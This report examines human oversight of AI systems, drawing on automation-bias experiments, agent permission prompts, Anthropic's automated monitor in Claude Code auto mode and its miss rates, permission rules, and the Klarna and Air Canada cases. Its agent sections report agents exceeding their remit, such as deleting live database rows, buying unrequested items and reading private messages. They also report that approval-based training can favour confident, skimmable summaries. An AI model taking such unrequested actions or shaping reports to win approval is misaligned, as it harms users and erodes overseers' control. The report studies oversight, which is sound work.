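Creation tasks are closest to what copilots do, but only 34 of the 370 effect sizes came from them. Their average effect of +0.19 could easily be due to chance, although the difference from decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro gave a reason for optimism in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*: with generative AI, people can draft, edit and rework a text repeatedly, while earlier systems mostly did one specific task.

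The search covered studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. ChatGPT had been out for only seven months by then, and most experiments take longer to run and publish, so the evidence is mainly about systems that classify or predict, much like the risk scores of the previous decade. Noy and Zhang's article came out in *Science* on 14 July 2023, two weeks too late to be included. There were also signs of change within the period. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall loss or gain.

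In October 2026 the same team published an analysis limited to generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents found and read the studies, which yielded 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. People with generative AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). Excluding the most unusual experiments reduced the loss to −0.20.

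So generative AI has not reversed the average loss, although these experiments include decisions as well as creation. Only 171 of the effect sizes, about 9%, included a score for the AI alone. Most researchers were still asking whether AI helps people. The answer can help a firm decide whether to buy a copilot, but it doesn't show whether staff should review the output. The analysis also lags behind the newest models because it covers only peer-reviewed papers.

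### When a review helps

The same reviewer can improve one system and make another worse. Suppose that every answer is either right or wrong, and let

- a be the share of the AI's answers that are right,
- c be the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects,
- f be the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils.

After the review, the share of right answers is a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c. This is higher than a only if

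(1 − a)c > af

The left side is what the reviewer gains by correcting errors, and the right side is what they lose by changing answers that were already right. For a reviewer who corrects 30% of errors and spoils 5% of right answers, the results for 1,000 answers are:

| AI alone | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | After review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90 | 35 | 75.5% |
| 80% | 60 | 40 | 82.0% |
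| 90% | 30 | 45 | 88.5% |
| 98% | 6 | 49 | 93.7% |

When an AI is more accurate, a reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. This reviewer corrects as many answers as they spoil when the AI is right c / (c + f) of the time, or about 86%. If the AI were right 98% of the time and the reviewer still corrected 30% of its errors, they would improve the results only if they spoiled fewer than 1 in 160 of its right answers.

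Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how much the result depends on the person checking the AI. It used the same interface and pool of participants for two tasks, and the AI was right 73% of the time on both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was 4 points worse than the AI alone. In classifying images of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was 17 points better than the AI alone. The AI was wrong on 27% of the bird images, so the participants must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. With the hotel reviews, they must have rejected at least 5% of its right answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

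The condition treats all mistakes as equally harmful, but they rarely are. With the 90% system, the reviewer in the table corrects 30 errors and spoils 45 right answers. The review is still worthwhile if a missed error does more than one and a half times as much harm as a spoiled answer. For example, a lawyer who makes nine good sentences clumsier but notices one ruinous liability clause has helped the client.

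The values of c and f aren't fixed either. Bainbridge's argument about rare failures suggests that people will catch a smaller share of errors as systems improve, because they have less reason to stay alert. But a reviewer can keep f low by changing only what they can show to be wrong. A clerk who edits a draft only when the order record contradicts it will spoil very few right answers, but one who goes by whether a sentence sounds right lacks that protection. A programmer can run the code before deciding whether to change it.

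### Who catches wrong suggestions

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) discusses automation bias and describes an experiment with 2,784 participants that measured both kinds of mistake by reviewers. In that experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), researchers showed online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and asked whether the figure was right. The researchers had written these figures by hand and included errors like those that language models had made on the same sort of table.

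Beck and colleagues call accepting a wrong figure undercorrection and rejecting a right one overcorrection. If every rejected wrong figure gets fixed, the undercorrection rate is 1 − c and the overcorrection rate is f. They scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

Half of the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. As the researchers expected, these participants rejected fewer figures and missed more errors. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Their judgments were correct 68% of the time, against 66% for the other participants, and this small difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. The same requirement might help with a more accurate AI, because there would be fewer errors to miss and more correct figures that people might otherwise reject.

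Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, sceptics were more accurate because they let fewer errors through. They also rejected more correct figures. This reduced their accuracy only a little because most of the scored figures were wrong. It would reduce it more with an AI that was right nine times in ten, so an employer can't conclude from this experiment that sceptics are always the better reviewers.

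A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference, though it was only 75 pence. It also made no difference whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, so early errors did not make people more careful.

How often participants caught an error depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught 82% of misspelt numbers, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. For one table, the AI's figure was right, but recognising this took specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

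If an AI is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who catches 82% of its errors can spoil up to 9% of its right answers before the review does more harm than good. A reviewer who catches 31% can spoil only about 3%. Reviewers therefore have to be much more careful about what they change when the errors are conceptual, and people who don't understand the rules will find that difficult.

Online workers with no stake in a task may be unusually poor reviewers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it covered and none in four others. In all four, experts did tasks that matched their work. The same was true of three of the nine, where the evidence of bias was much weaker. Expertise evidently helps, but it doesn't fully protect against the bias. The consultants in Boston Consulting Group's experiment were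 also experts at familiar work, with their bonuses at stake, and GPT-4 still led many of them to choose the wrong brand.

Recchia and colleagues gave people long answers from a version of GPT-4, told them the model was usually but not always right, and let them research its claims online. Researching the claims made participants more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

The same team reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people chatting with a language model had outperformed both the model and people alone. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Recchia and colleagues think that many participants succeeded by answering what they already knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. This strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't. As models learn more,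 a reviewer's general knowledge adds less, but information the model hasn't seen, such as what a customer said on the phone, remains useful.

### Making people answer first

If people anchor on a suggestion, one possible remedy is to have them think before they see it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 online participants. They looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

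Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others got one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which make it harder to accept a suggestion quickly. In the first, participants had to give their own answer before seeing the suggestion and could then change it. In the second, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it.

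| | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 57% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of AI errors that people avoided, but these participants still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had never seen its answer. Their overall score was no better than that of people who saw the suggestion at once. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so avoiding more of its errors should have added almost 5 points to their total. The total rose by only 1 point, so they must also have rejected more right suggestions. The averages imply that f rose from roughly 28% to 33%.

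Accepting every AI suggestion would have identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, well above any group's score. Forcing people to think made them rely less on the AI, which helps overall only if their own judgment is good enough. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so there is no evidence here that committing to an answer first works better than waiting half a minute.

This independence required some extra effort from users and caused some annoyance. People rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from them than those who don't. When asked whether they would like to use the system frequently, people rated the forcing designs only slightly lower than the immediate suggestions, 3.62 out of 5 against 3.78, a difference that could be chance. But Buçinca and colleagues also found that the less people liked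 and trusted a system, the better they did when it was wrong. A company that chooses its copilot's design by user satisfaction may therefore end up with one whose users catch fewer errors.

Other remedies have produced similar trade-offs. Recchia and colleagues had some participants read a model's arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. This improved accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a test with clinicians, selective prediction, in which a system withholds its suggestion when it is unsure, reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led them to miss more cases (*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives*, 2025).

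Changing how people and AI divide the work looks more promising than changing when the AI's suggestion appears. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation, and experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways, but it fits the condition for a useful review. If each side does the part it is better at, people have fewer chances to spoil the AI's correct answers.

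People and AI can also do the same task separately and pool the results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of scientific papers, with 45 scientists judging the criticisms. A human and an AI reviewer overlapped on only 5.1% of criticisms, and two humans on 3.4%, so in both pairings each reviewer added many points the other had missed. Two AI reviewers overlapped on 20.9%, so a second AI adds fewer new points. Of the criticisms that only the AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct, and someone would still have to remove the rest. Working separately prevents anchoring, because neither side starts from the other's draft. But the person has to do the whole job, which loses most of the time a copilot is meant to save.

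## Agents from 2024: from approving each step to setting limits

Unlike a copilot, an agent may change files, send messages or spend money before anyone looks at the result. In November 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect a model to outside services. Three months later it released Claude Code, a coding agent that has provided much of the evidence on how people supervise agents.

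At first, Claude Code required the user's permission before running a command or changing a file, which put a person in the loop for nearly every step that could do harm. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had stopped making this step-by-step approval the default for most users.

### How an agent runs

An agent works by calling tools in a loop. A tool is an operation that another program provides, such as looking up an order or deleting a file. The language model itself still only produces text. The program around it carries out the requests in that text and feeds the results back. For the £40 refund, the loop might go like this:

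1. The program gives the model the customer's message, the shop's refund policy and a list of tools.
2. The model's output is a request to search for the customer's order. The program runs the search and finds an order for £40.
3. The program adds this result to the text and runs the model again. The model now requests the courier's tracking record, which shows that the parcel came nine days late.
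4. With that result added, the model requests a payment of £40.
5. The payment system confirms the refund, the model writes to the customer, and the loop ends.

Coding agents often write a plan that the user can approve or reject before the work starts. Each step then depends on the results of earlier ones, so if the search in step 2 returned the wrong order, the mistake would carry through to the payment.

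An approval prompt appears between the model's request and the program's action, for example just before the payment in step 4. A separate program can also sit at this point and allow, block or refer each request, as Yan (2026) explains in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*

Agents change the answer on the fourth point of comparison, whether the system shows or acts. Some software acted without approval long before 2022, but agents differ from it in more than degree. The designers of trading software decided in advance what kinds of action it could take, whereas an agent chooses its actions as it goes, often from a long list of tools. Its supervisor has to authorise actions instead of judging a text.

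A clerk checking a draft can compare the whole draft with the order record, but someone approving an agent's command has to predict what it will do and decide whether the task calls for it. The finished product may not show whether they got this right. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, point out that an agent can delete data or read secret files without leaving any trace in the code it delivers. The difference is therefore one of kind when an agent chooses its own actions, because a reviewer who checks only the result will miss some of what needs checking.

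### From approving actions to interrupting them

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that the company's customers had built. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, approving no individual actions, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.) Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each action and instead watch for trouble, moving from in the loop to on the loop. Anthropic argues that the ability to intervene is what matters, and that legally requiring approval of every action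 would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

The reasons people gave for interrupting make this less reassuring. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 65% said they stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. People evidently interrupt mainly to get the work they wanted. Those interruptions are useful, but they don't show that people would stop a dangerous action in time.

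Watching also gets harder as agents work for longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of the longest one in a thousand Claude Code turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Few people will watch a screen for that long. The comparison between new and experienced users is limited because it covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was therefore an exceptionally heavy user and may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

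Agents can also pause without being interrupted. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. These requests involve a person only if the model detects its own uncertainty. In the refund example, if the agent had found the wrong order, nothing would prompt it to ask.

Outside Claude Code, Anthropic could see individual tool calls but not whole sessions. Claude classified 73% of nearly a million such calls as involving a person in some way. Anthropic treats this figure as an upper limit because some of the calls classified this way had no human involvement. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Of all the actions, 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

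Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who give an agent more freedom make up for it by checking its remaining requests more closely. Those who reported giving more autonomy also reported approving actions without close review more often. Reading code carefully and authorising actions carefully seem to be separate habits. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, close to the 67% of other developers who did so.

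Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how much and how long people had used agents. Respondents described their own habits, and they were volunteers recruited largely through LinkedIn and a paid survey site, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. But respondents would be more likely to exaggerate their care than to understate it.

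### Single requests and whole plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of individual permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Anthropic sees the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users approve requests carelessly. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, an attentive user would approve 97. But the number of requests makes careless approval likely. Anthropic says developers may face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. At 20 seconds each, 100 decisions would take 33 minutes.

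Approval prompts are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents that work on files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt gave the user too little information (a few reports involved both). The prompts showed the command the agent would run but not what it would do to the user's files.

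A plan is easier to judge than individual steps. It describes the work in terms of the user's goal, the user reviews it once, and rejecting it wastes little effort because the agent hasn't done anything yet. The user also knows what they want, which the model doesn't. Reviewing plans therefore divides the work according to what each side knows. In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, combinations of people and AI tended to do better when each handled different parts of a task.

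The 39% shows that users read plans and form opinions about them, which can't be inferred from the 97% for single requests. But the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans people caught, since users may reject a plan because they prefer another method or because it reminds them of something they forgot to ask for.

Approving a plan also doesn't determine what the agent will do. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions. A plan to find the late order, check the policy and refund the customer is sound, but the agent could still refund the wrong parcel while following it. Plan review is good at catching a wrong goal or method, but it can't catch mistakes the agent makes when it carries out the plan.

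A checkpoint partway through a task could catch some of these mistakes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming an agent's work at intermediate points to confirming it all at the end. For instance, the shop's agent could show the clerk the order it had found before making the payment, without asking about the searches that led to it.

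### People against an automated check

To measure how many dangerous requests people stop, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

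The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which a separate model reviews actions before they run and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Auto mode stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers stopped 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table can be calculated from these.

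| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the automated check and a person would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about 0.6 percentage points more than the automated check alone. That gain would require someone to answer every prompt.

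The gain is even smaller than the testers' overall record would suggest. If people and the check had missed commands independently, people would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the check allowed, but they caught only 6. Commands that were hard for the check to recognise seem to have been hard for people too.

The share of dangerous commands that people stopped also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed level. One would expect this decline from the irony that Bainbridge described, since the agent's requests were nearly always harmless.

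There are several reasons to be careful with these results. Anthropic commissioned the comparison and sells the product that came out ahead. It also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and according to the same article, Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose and couldn't compare a command with their own intentions, which is a real user's main advantage. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and people shouldn't have needed to know the project to stop them.

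The experiment also measured only one of the two kinds of mistake a review can make. Anthropic gives no figure for how many harmless commands the testers rejected. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the first version of the automated check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own employees.

That version did less well on real cases of an agent going too far. It allowed about nine (17%) of 52 actions that employees had refused or someone had later flagged. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. An attentive user could judge better than any model whether they had agreed. Fifty-two cases are too few for a precise rate, and Anthropic has since changed the check. In later tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, the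 changes cut the check's miss rate on deliberately hostile cases from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion as the experiment, but it is weaker. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

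The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it can't give the rate of harm across all sessions. If the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, for example, flagged sessions with serious harm would make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions, and auto mode would look slightly worse. The real flagging rates may be very different, but the conclusion depends on them. People who chose auto mode may also have given the agent different work.

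Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. In late October, Anthropic began making it the default in most Claude apps on those plans, which extended the change beyond programmers. Enterprise customers had to opt in at first, and users can switch back.

Under this default, the user is out of the loop for most individual actions unless they are watching. In Claude Code, the check returns control to the user if it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems, and in its earlier article it called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" in such cases. The testers' results suggest that an approval prompt alone won't produce careful review, so a company that follows this advice would have to give reviewers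 enough time, and few enough requests, to read each one.

### Rules written in advance

People can also limit an agent before it starts. A shop might let its agent look up any order, forbid it to delete records, and require approval for refunds above £50. In principle, such rules let a person make each decision once, when they have time to think.

Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions, such as answering emails and booking a ride to the airport. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on actions that a model had referred to them, which included all seven that went beyond the tasks. The third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow",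 "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Automated review first | Own rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

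The people who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest excessive actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which mostly postponed the decision. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action individually. Part of this gap is because the strictest participants had already blocked some actions with "never" rules, so the assistant didn't ask about them. But even counting those actions, the rule writers blocked fewer in total. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under the rules.

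An approval wasn't always a mistake. Most participants in every group let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. The experiment involved no real money or messages, and Yan recruited some of the third group later than the others. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between rules and approving everything was still statistically reliable, but the difference between rules and automated review was not.

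Participants who approved every action stopped nearly 60% of the excessive ones, while Anthropic's testers stopped under 14% of dangerous commands. The two experiments are too different to compare directly, but their differences suggest what helps people catch harmful actions. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, and only 18 appeared in the whole session, seven of them about something out of place. Anthropic's testers had to notice a single dangerous command among many routine ones.

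Many programmers make the opposite mistake and write rules that permit too much. Anthropic found that by June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether. Like Yan's participants, who left most decisions for later, these programmers had set few limits that would stop an agent.

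Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they decide whether to allow an agent's action. Their answers depended on what the action could affect, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. The same command may be harmless in a test environment and disastrous on a live system, so a rule based on the command alone isn't enough. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended, and that they make clear which actions can be undone. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may keep clicking "yes" out of fatigue.

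For the shop, this favours limits that software can enforce without anyone watching, such as a maximum for each refund and for the day's total. If the agent can pay at most £50 per order and £1,000 a day, the manager knows the largest possible loss before the agent starts. But the manager doesn't know which customers will get the wrong refund, so someone still has to find that out afterwards.

### Checking the finished work

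In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people find an agent's mistakes after it has finished. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, some of whom said they accepted results without reading them closely and realised this only when something went wrong. In the main experiment, 36 people who could program in Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three.

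In each round, the agent's code was correct on one task and visibly failed automated checks on another. On the third, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own examples and question the agent. They were told in the instructions that passing the checks didn't guarantee that everything was right.

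Of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, participants fixed 28, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had done some checking:

| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Looked into a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
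| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(They fixed the other two defects without a targeted test.)

In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work wouldn't necessarily reveal the error. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The largest loss in the table comes at this step, where participants had to think of what might be wrong before they could test for it. A log of an employee's activity would show that they ran tests and asked questions, but it would be little help in judging whether the tests could have found an error.

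A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. When a silent defect came right after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct result came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so this is at most a hint. The 39% also depends on which defects the researchers planted, since participants fixed from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Real projects are also far larger than these exercises.

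### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

All of these checks depend on people who can still recognise a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony to agents, arguing that working with them gradually takes this ability away: "oversight degrades the overseer". The abilities they say fade include critical judgment and a grasp of what the agent is currently doing, as well as attention and skill.

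They add that the damage could also affect the agents themselves. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users approve their work. A tired user tends to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If developers count that approval as success, training will favour such summaries, and users will approve the next one even less carefully.

The evidence for fading attention is better than the evidence for lost skill. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers shows that attention fades within a session, which a break might fix, but not that people lose skill over months. For evidence of lost skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on studies of other kinds of automation, early research on writing essays with a language model, and users' own reports. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who rated themselves as advanced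 Python programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, so knowledge of the subject matters. But experience with AI agents made no measurable difference in either direction. With 36 participants, that isn't strong evidence against a gradual loss of skill, but it also doesn't support the idea that people become better supervisors simply by using agents.

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies, some for the developers who build agents and some for the organisations that use them.

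| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The user records their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Choosing what needs a decision | The agent finishes a unit of work and presents it as a whole for review |
| Monitoring the reviewers | The organisation plants known errors to see whether reviewers catch them |
| Training | Staff regularly do the task without AI |
| Workload | Staff take breaks and rotate between tasks |
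| Job design | The reviewer doesn't benefit from approving the output |

Planted errors look especially useful because they measure the share of mistakes a reviewer catches, which approval rates can't. They may also help reviewers improve. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their first-round results, the share of silent defects participants fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second round, though practice with the tasks may explain part of the increase. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers could misuse the data, and that staff may learn to satisfy the measure instead of checking better. Several of the other remedies take working time, which companies hope to save by using agents.

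They also answer three objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise while keeping track of a plan with many steps. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt before the agents change again. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often, which is some evidence of adaptation. But most interruptions seem to concern the direction of the work, so the adaptation may not extend to catching dangerous actions.

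Another objection is that better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and several of their remedies are tools. But they argue that explanations can be wrong or can anchor the reader, and that no interface can make up for a reviewer who is exhausted or doesn't know the subject. Wu and colleagues' survey partly supports both views. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve several kinds of sensitive action without careful review, so having something concrete to look at may help. Yet 63% of developers found at least half of the listed supervision tasks very or extremely demanding, even though most said agents reduced their workload.

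The last objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown such reliability to be achievable, and that training on users' preferences won't produce it if users prefer fluent, agreeable answers. Anthropic's default, however, can work even if the agent is unreliable, as long as a separate check makes fewer mistakes than a person clicking through prompts. It had such a check for clearly dangerous commands. Mitchell and colleagues also accept automated checks, but only for properties that require no judgment. Deciding whether "clean up the old orders" gives an agent permission to delete them does require judgment, and the person who wrote the instruction is best placed to decide.

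## Customer service, medicine and software: where people were removed, kept or brought back

Experiments can measure how well people check an AI system, but employers also have to decide whether those checks are worth paying for. Customer service departments, hospitals and software companies have made different choices. In each field, some decisions now take effect without a person while others still need one, and a few organisations have brought people back.

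### Klarna's assistant and its return to human staff

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, announced first-month results for a customer service assistant built on OpenAI's models. The assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and could handle refunds and returns as well as answer questions. According to OpenAI, it did the work of 700 full-time staff, and customers were about as satisfied with it as with human agents. Fortune (2024) reported that the assistant had already changed whom Klarna hired.

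The figure of 700 works out at about 3,300 conversations a month for each agent replaced, or one every three minutes over 21 eight-hour working days. People could keep up that pace only if the conversations were short or they handled several at once, so the assistant was probably answering a lot of simple questions.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that putting cost first had lowered the quality of service. Klarna began a pilot with human agents who worked remotely and logged in when needed. The pilot started with two agents, according to Mezha.Media's *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки*, a Ukrainian report on the interview. Siemiatkowski wanted customers to know that they could always speak to a person. By July 2026, IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* reported that Klarna had resumed recruiting staff for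 complex cases, because the assistant handled routine enquiries well but struggled with cases that needed judgment or empathy.

This was a fairly small reversal. Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* reports that Klarna had about 3,000 staff in February 2026, down from around 7,000 in 2022, and that Siemiatkowski expected fewer than 2,000 by 2030. These numbers cover the whole company, so they don't show how many people work in customer service. But Klarna evidently kept automation as the default and changed which customers could reach a human agent.

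The returning staff don't check the assistant's answers either. They take over conversations that go badly, much as Lamanna described in 2022. This works when the assistant detects a problem or the customer notices one. A customer who gets a false but plausible answer has no reason to ask for a person.

Figures on how many customer contacts end without involving a person have the same weakness. Klarna's two-thirds figure counts the conversations its assistant had, whether or not it solved the problem. Ingka Group, which runs most Ikea stores, has a chatbot that can handle about 47% of enquiries, but that figure has the same limit. IBTimes UK reports that Ingka retrained many customer service employees as interior design advisers instead of cutting around 8,500 jobs, and that its design business brought in €1.3 billion in 2024.

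Klarna's newest product leaves approval to the customer. In November 2026 the company opened a waiting list for an assistant that shops, makes bookings and handles returns. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* explains that the assistant drafts email replies for the customer to approve. Under a separate arrangement with the payments company Adyen, shoppers who use an AI agent must confirm each purchase before paying through Klarna, according to The Paypers' *Adyen adds Klarna to AI agent checkout*. Customers are much better placed to judge whether they want a product than whether the agent has described the returns policy correctly.

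### Air Canada and the customer as checker

Jake Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada concerned an error of that second kind. On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that they could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Relying on this answer, Moffatt bought two flights. The airline then refused the refund because its policy excluded applications made after travel.

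The chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct policy, and Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have read it there. It also argued that the airline couldn't be held liable for information from a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, called the second "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that should have cost C$979.48, and won the difference of C$650.88. With interest and fees, Air Canada had to pay C$812.02.

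Air Canada did not explain what kind of chatbot it was, and the conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT. The type of chatbot did not affect the outcome, because Rivers required the company to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate, whether they came from a chatbot or a fixed web page. A small-claims decision in British Columbia doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but the reasoning would apply equally to a generative assistant.

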